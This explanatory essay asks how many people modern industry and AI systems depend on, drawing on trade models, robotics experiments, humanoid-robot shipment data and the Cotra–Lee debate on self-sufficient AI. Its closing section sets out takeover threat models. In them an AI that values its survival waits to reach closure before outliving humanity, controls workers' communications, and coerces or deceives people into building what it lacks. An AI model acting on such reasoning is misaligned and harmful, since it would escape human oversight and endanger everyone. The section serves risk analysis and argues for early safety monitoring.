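Thwaites bought a toaster for £3.94 and took it apart. He said in a 2011 WRVO interview that it had about 400 parts made of roughly 100 materials. He cut the list to five: iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009), he visited disused mines and consulted experts in mining, oil drilling and recycling. His own toaster took nine months to make and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original.

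Thwaites (2010), in *The Toaster Project*, told a reader that his toaster's heating element melted when he plugged it in, although Dezeen describes the toaster as working. He had also not managed to make insulation for the wires. He had meant to use only pre-industrial tools but admits that he "cheated quite a lot".

One untrained person's attempt is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do, but Thwaites did overcome some of his ignorance by experimenting. He said in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* that he made workable iron in a microwave oven by trying different times, crucibles and charcoal mixtures. Experimenting could not reduce the number of materials he needed, so he left out about 95 of them. He later doubted that anyone could build a smartphone in one lifetime, even with perfect knowledge, because a person can only work so fast.

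### How many people an industry needs

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it would take to maintain the current level of technology. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his lower bound of 100 million, which he based on the number of specialties. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. A niche that needs 500 experts also needs about 20 new ones trained each year, and the trainers need successors too. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his upper bound of about a billion, roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones.

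Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* gives an estimate of 600 million people. This includes 400 million people in the United States, 100 million who make goods and services for export to Americans, and another 100 million who supply those workers. Like Stross's upper bound, the estimate is based on a group that already sustains a modern economy, so it suggests how many people would be enough, though a smaller group with simpler products might also manage.

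A calculation for Mars gives a minimum of only 110 settlers. It compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. Let rᵢ be the yearly hours that a person living alone would spend on activity i, and let n be the number of settlers. Because a group can share equipment and specialize, each person's time for that activity falls to rᵢ divided by a power of n. The settlement survives if

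r₁/n^a₁ + r₂/n^a₂ + … ≤ T

where T is the working time each person has, about 31 percent of the year. The exponent a is large for work that people can easily share. With 100 settlers, the time each spends on making oxygen falls to a twenty-fifth of what it would be alone (a = 0.7), but the time spent on building homes falls only to a quarter (a = 0.3).

The settlers in this calculation live without computers or robots, but they still have to make solar cells, spacesuits, iron and glass. The hours for each task are rough guesses. A more serious weakness is that the calculation counts hours but not skills. It treats about a quarter of the settlers as unproductive, so some 80 workers would need to have all the settlement's skills between them. Only one or two people would have many of these skills, and the settlement could lose a skill in a single accident.

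Documents might help recover a lost skill. Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), named after a disputed theory that Tasmania's small, isolated population gradually lost complex skills, includes a discussion of skill loss on a spaceship. One reader thought a crew with its library intact could re-establish any skill it needed. Another mentioned the opposing view that technical documents are not enough without living experts to explain the subtleties.

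In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss how many people today's AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far AI could reduce that number by telling unskilled people what to do through earpieces. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if there were also millions of robots. Lee expects that it would still take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world and someone has to be at each site the industry needs, such as a mine in Chile.

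| Estimate | Number of people | What they would maintain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars settlement | 110 | Survival without computers or robots | Hours of work |
| Cotra and Lee | Tens of millions | Today's AI systems | Guesswork |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Current technology | Specialties, training and existing populations |
| Crooked Timber | 600 million | Modern production and innovation | US population plus foreign suppliers |

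The estimates differ by a factor of millions largely because they cover different industries. None is based on a list of the skills a modern industry uses.

### Why one more capability may be worth nothing

Trade data offer an indirect way to study such a list. In 2000, Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands each had about 15 million people, but Cameroon exported 91 of 772 kinds of product, Chile 487 and the Netherlands 745. Countries that exported few kinds of product also tended to export ones that many other countries exported.

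*The Network Structure of Economic Output* (Hausmann and Hidalgo, 2011) proposes a model to explain this pattern. In the model, each product requires a set of capabilities, and a country can make the product only if it has all of them. Capabilities include more than know-how: they are anything needed for production that the country can't easily import, such as skilled leather tanners or a working port.

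Suppose there are A possible capabilities and N possible products. Each product needs any given capability with probability q, and a country has k of the capabilities. A capability is no obstacle if the product doesn't need it, which has probability 1 − q, or if the product needs it and the country has it, which has probability q × k/A. The product is possible only if this holds for all A capabilities, so the expected number of products is

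N × (1 − q + q × k/A)^A.

In Hausmann and Hidalgo's example, there are 50 capabilities and the average product needs 30 of them. The table shows the results of their formula for 10,000 possible products.

| Capabilities the country has | Products it can make | Products gained from one more capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 17 | 16 |
| 45 | 453 | 402 |
| 49 | 5,468 | 4,532 |

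A country with few capabilities has little reason to acquire another, because any new product would still require several others it lacks. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the **quiescence trap**. It worsens as products require a larger share of all capabilities or as the total number of capabilities grows.

The model fits the trade data best with 65 to 80 capabilities. Nobody observed these capabilities directly, and each could stand for a large bundle of skills, so the number isn't a count of real skills. The simple version of the model also predicts less variation between countries than there is. *The Dynamics of Nestedness Predicts the Evolution of Industrial Ecosystems* (2012) found that this version doesn't reproduce how closely the exports of less diversified countries overlap with those of more diversified ones, while a version with a uniform distribution does. The trap depends less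 on these details, because it appears whenever products need several capabilities at once and the capabilities a country has are unrelated to the ones its products need.

The designer of a starting kit wouldn't choose capabilities at random, though. In the five-tool industry, the kit with a mold, a motor and a robot arm made nothing, while some pairs of tools made everything. A designer can pick the 30 capabilities needed to make one useful product. We can use the model to explain why an arbitrary small kit would probably fail, but not to calculate how small a good one could be.

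Outside help is another way out of the trap. Hausmann and Hidalgo point out that shirtmakers may once have had to master everything from product design to distribution, but many countries can now start with just cutting and sewing because foreign companies do the rest. A lunar kit that received knowledge from Earth would have a similar advantage.

### If everyone in the chip industry vanished

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would lack the tacit knowledge of thousands of people in Taiwan, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

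The United States faced a smaller case of this kind around 2000, when it decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, after about a decade without production. Few records existed, and most of the original workers had left. The new material had quality problems until engineers discovered that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients. The old process had depended on that impurity, though nobody had realized it. Recovering this one material took most of a decade, even with the rest of American industry available. Still, the engineers found by experiment what the original workers couldn't have told them.

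Cotra's first reply to Lee is that by the time AI might have to manage without people, companies will already have trained it on this work because automating it is profitable. Lee is less sure, because he expects that most routine tasks in chip factories are already automated and that the remaining people are there to fix things. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, adds that many suppliers further up the chain have less reason to pay for such training. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs at those suppliers.

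Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it can start from textbooks, do a job badly at first, and then improve by trial and error. Thwaites learned to smelt iron this way.

Researchers could test the first reply by counting the repairs and adjustments that AI and robots handle without human help in chip factories and at their suppliers. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole production chain and track how many people it still needs. If AI took over the routine work but the number of repair specialists stayed the same, that would support Lee. To test the second reply, researchers could give an AI and its robots an unfamiliar production line and its manuals, but no access to experts, and measure how long they take to make good products.

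Nobody has run such a test on a chip factory, but biology laboratories provide some evidence. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, with answers that are hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. This suggests that AI can work out much supposedly tacit knowledge from written sources.

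Having access to that knowledge doesn't guarantee the skill to use it by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient by suggesting changes and learning from the results. This result supports Cotra's second reply, although people did the physical work.

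In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI agents still lagged behind humans at learning on the job. Models have improved quickly since then, so that judgment may be out of date.

Learning to make chips by trial and error would be slower than improving a laboratory method, however intelligent the learner. If a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about one chip in 23,000 gets through all of them without a failure. At 99.9 percent, more than a third do. A complete run takes about three months, so ten years is enough time for about 40 consecutive runs. Engineers can save time by testing a few steps separately and running many wafers at once, but some faults show up only in a finished chip.

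## An AI that can think and plan but lacks robots and factories

Learning to make chips by trial and error takes physical work as well as intelligence, and an AI that exists only as software on someone else's servers can't do that work itself. In January 2026, Cotra proposed **self-sufficient AI** as a milestone that covers both. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined it as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

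The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to maintain a power plant through robots, but if power companies still used people for that work, there would be no robots on site to take over when those people died. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace them.

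Copying software onto other people's computers is much easier than rebuilding the industry that makes them. An AI that spread to a thousand rented servers would still depend on the same power stations, technicians and chip factories as before. If a tenth of the servers' chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would be left after seven years. Cotra points out that AI systems could fit more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but they would eventually run out of improvements and need more chips.

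The argument that an AI without a body could still become self-sufficient goes roughly like this:

1. AI can supply the design and control that factories now get from people.
2. It can first act through human workers, purchased goods and existing machines.
3. The present economy is a rich parts environment, so the AI's own seed can be small.
4. AI and robots can take over the remaining human tasks one by one.

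If all this is true, an AI that starts with no robots or factories of its own could still reach closure. Companies that automate their work for profit could take many of the steps, so the AI would not need a secret plan.

### Can AI supply the design and control?

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much AI helps people use an unfamiliar robot (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot fetch the ball without human steering.

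The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team struggled until the organizers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, the experiment gives only a very rough idea of how much Claude helped.

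In a second *Project Fetch* report less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control to finish the task.

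The robot came with working legs, sensors and software for walking, and AI systems depend heavily on such ready-made abilities. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several models controlled robots at different levels of detail. When the models had to choose each movement of a simulated arm, the best one completed only 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model could make a fallen humanoid stand up. Models did far better when they supervised a separately trained controller that proposed the movements, although the controller did even better alone on familiar tasks.

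The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot balanced, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models computed.

These results were soon out of date. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released that September, painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

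The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, a task close to real factory work. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

An AI that can reliably do most steps of a physical job may still fail at the whole job. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* divides the job of using a drone to find and follow a person in an office into five tasks, each with a baseline set by engineers working with AI. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, passed the baseline on four tasks but failed at turning video into a three-dimensional map. When it flew the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and could not get from room to room.

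The best objection to the claim about control is that an AI may know what to do but be unable to do it in a physical setting. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so these rates wouldn't apply to normal use. But an AI that can explain how to run a foundry may similarly misread what is happening in one. It would also lack much of the foundry workers' tacit knowledge.

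### Acting through people and purchases

An AI without robots can still buy things and give instructions. In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work. An AI managing a construction company could do something similar on a larger scale, and its workers wouldn't need unusual equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labor and expect it to come before fully automated factories. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise them as they worked. It would also coordinate whole projects and redesign production. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

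| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work |
| Total | About 10 times | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

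The total is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, because a top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers. It may also have better machines, which an AI can't supply through advice. The estimate also leaves out limits on equipment and materials. Twice as many workers can't get twice as much steel from a blast furnace that already runs day and night. In Binder's model of the American economy, running factories at emergency levels raises the growth rate by only about 40 percent, which suggests that existing equipment has limited room for more output. Even a tenfold gain would happen only once, whereas machines that build more machines can keep doubling.

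People may also refuse to cooperate. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI with money might not need their wholehearted support, because workers often know little about a project's purpose, and a supplier of electric motors seldom asks what the motors are for. But a project large enough to rebuild an industry would be hard to hide from regulators, banks and suppliers.

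### A small start inside a large economy

NASA's lunar seed had to contain two acid plants because nobody on the Moon sells acid. An AI on Earth can order acid, motors and circuit boards, much as the builders of RepRap printers do. To put this in terms of capability closure, let S be the set of things the AI controls and E the set of things other people will sell it. The AI can reach everything in

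cl(S ∪ E),

the closure of the two sets combined. Since E contains most of what modern industry makes, S could start as little more than a bank account and an internet connection.

If everyone died, the AI would soon have no outside supplies except what was left in warehouses. It would then have to make everything its industry needs using only what that industry produces. While parts are easy to buy, it can be hard to see how far the AI is from being able to do this. For example, an AI that bought all its motors might own a million robot arms and be unable to make a replacement for any of them.

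Where finished parts are readily available, an AI can start with a small kit, but it depends on outside supply until it can make everything it needs. The independent industry it must eventually build is no smaller than it would be without those parts, and nobody knows how large that is. Suppliers can also refuse to sell or may run out of stock, as could easily happen with ASML's lithography machines.

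Cotra argues that AI companies could build or buy their own suppliers if the existing ones were slow to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. That seems optimistic for an industry whose suppliers include mines and power companies, although she is right that AI companies automate their own work aggressively.

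### Robots in late 2026

Whether machines can take over the remaining human tasks depends on how many robots there are, what they can do, how long they last and whether they can make more robots.

Companies are producing humanoid robots by the tens of thousands, but the counts differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a fourth.

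| Who counted | Robots covered | Shipments, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| Chinese industry group led by Zhang Feng | China | More than 40,000 |

The highest figure probably uses a broad definition of a humanoid. Unitree had built around 18,000 two-legged robots in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's total at 20,000 by September. These two companies make about three-quarters of the world's humanoids by Counterpoint's count. Even by that count, shipments were almost four times as high as a year earlier.

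Factories could soon produce far more humanoid robots. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. Actual output may be lower, and few of these robots will be useful unless they can do more kinds of work.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews what robots could do without human control in February. Thousands of self-driving trucks haul ore in mines, and warehouse robots pick up varied items with over 99 percent reliability. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids succeed 99 percent of the time at plugging connectors into battery packs, and work at human speed. But no robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture or connected the cables inside a computer case. Robots did best where people had arranged the surroundings for them,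 and few had shown that they could handle new objects or places without more training.

Progress has sped up since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five tests that date back to January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent by November. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the paper's ranking. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

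There is much less evidence on how long robots last. Rivière and Denain mostly report success rates, which don't show how often a machine needs repair. In their best example of uninterrupted work, a robot folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours without human help, at about 60 percent of human speed. A robot that can work for a day could still wear out its motors in a month.

Robots have helped to make other robots for decades. The Japanese company FANUC has used its own robot arms to build more arms since the early 2000s, with parts of its production running unattended for weeks. Humanoids from the Chinese company UBTECH have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. These factories still depend on people for maintenance and on suppliers for chips and other parts, so they resemble the first stage of NASA's 1980 plan more than a closed industry. Zhang says Chinese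 companies now make everything from the key chips to the complete robot, but, as with Ford's cars, this closure covers the product and not the factories and workers behind it.

Cost may delay automation even where robots can do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

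*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, uses welding as an example. A robot can make the weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts, climbs ladders and checks the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as a person.

The 40-year estimate assumes that robot prices fall by about 3 percent a year, which would halve them in about 23 years. Forethought expects robots to become twice as easy to make after their number has doubled one to five times. If the number of humanoids kept quadrupling every year, those doublings would take six months to two and a half years. A 3 percent annual price decline seems too slow for a product whose output is rising this fast, but the faster forecast depends on continued quadrupling, and few industries sustain that rate for long.

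### Cotra and Lee's disagreement

In a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect. He once wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still uncommon, even though he could think of no major breakthrough they needed. Other robot forecasts have also been too optimistic, such as a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction, quoted by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

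Cotra's forecast relies on AI first speeding up its own development. A later Planned Obsolescence post defines "adequacy" as the point when machines can make at least some progress in a field without any people. Cotra expects AI to reach this point in AI research within a couple of years, and to do such research better without people about three years after that. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data, so most of the remaining work would be building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them. Lee doubts that intelligence would remove the physical delays so quickly. Cotra also considers the molecular route to self-sufficiency a serious possibility, while Lee thinks it might take decades.

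Lee argues that current robots are far worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies.

The experiments with Claude give her some support. People could steer the robot dog well enough for it to bring back the ball, and an experienced researcher later programmed it to do so by itself, so its body was capable of the task. When Berman and colleagues gave one model a pointer for locating objects, its success rate with the same simulated arm rose from 6 to 32 percent. But neither task required a delicate sense of touch, so these results don't show that current hands are good enough to repair machinery. Lee accepts that poor hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign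 other machines with bigger knobs.

A human body can work for decades and heal small injuries. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. A million such robots would need 52 million elbow motors a year.

Repairing the robots would also take labor. If a robot works for F hours between failures and each repair takes r hours of robot work, repairs use a fraction r/F of the robots' work. For a robot that runs for 160 hours between failures and takes 8 hours to repair, that is 5 percent, which an industry could sustain. If it failed every 8 hours, the robots would spend all their time repairing one another. Time between failures is therefore one of the most useful figures that robot makers could publish.

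Lee thinks that once a working prototype exists, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion good robots that might be needed. Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, slightly above the rate Counterpoint's figures imply. The total would pass 100 million in 2036 if output doubled every year, or in 2032 if it quadrupled every year.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since been rising about that fast. But he also wanted to see lower costs and easier repair, and the evidence on repair is still weak.

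Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, because a person is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Binder's calculation suggests that this much automation would be enough for enormous growth, but the industry would still stop if the people disappeared. Companies therefore have less of a profit incentive to automate the last tasks than the earlier ones. This is probably the best objection to the claim that automation will continue until nobody is needed.

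Cotra thinks general-purpose robots could learn these leftover tasks together, much as language models learned many kinds of writing and programming at once. If Lee is right, the number of people AI needs could fall a lot without reaching zero.

### Closure and catastrophic risk

An AI that killed everyone before reaching closure would stop running too, because power stations would shut down for lack of fuel or repairs and the data centers would lose power. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AI systems would have to reach it before they could outlive humanity.

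This gives an AI that values its survival a reason to wait, but it does not guarantee that people are safe until then. An AI might not care whether it survives, or might believe it had reached closure when it still lacked some minor part. Stockpiles also make the threshold less definite. With enough spare chips for ten years, an AI that could already run its power plants and robots would have ten years to learn to make chips without people. It might consider that a reasonable gamble.

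Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on humans for important physical work. Governments already depend on the farmers and power workers they rule. This dependence gives workers power only if enough of them can refuse to work at the same time, and an AI that directed their work and communications might be able to prevent that.

The number of people an AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. An AI that needs millions of workers has to keep a large part of society running and cooperative, but Cotra points out that if it needs only a thousand, a small group who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides might be enough. An AI could also persuade or deceive people into building what it lacks, as happens in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Cotra argues that people should not wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put safety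 measures in place, and that they could watch for AI systems trying to become less dependent on humans.
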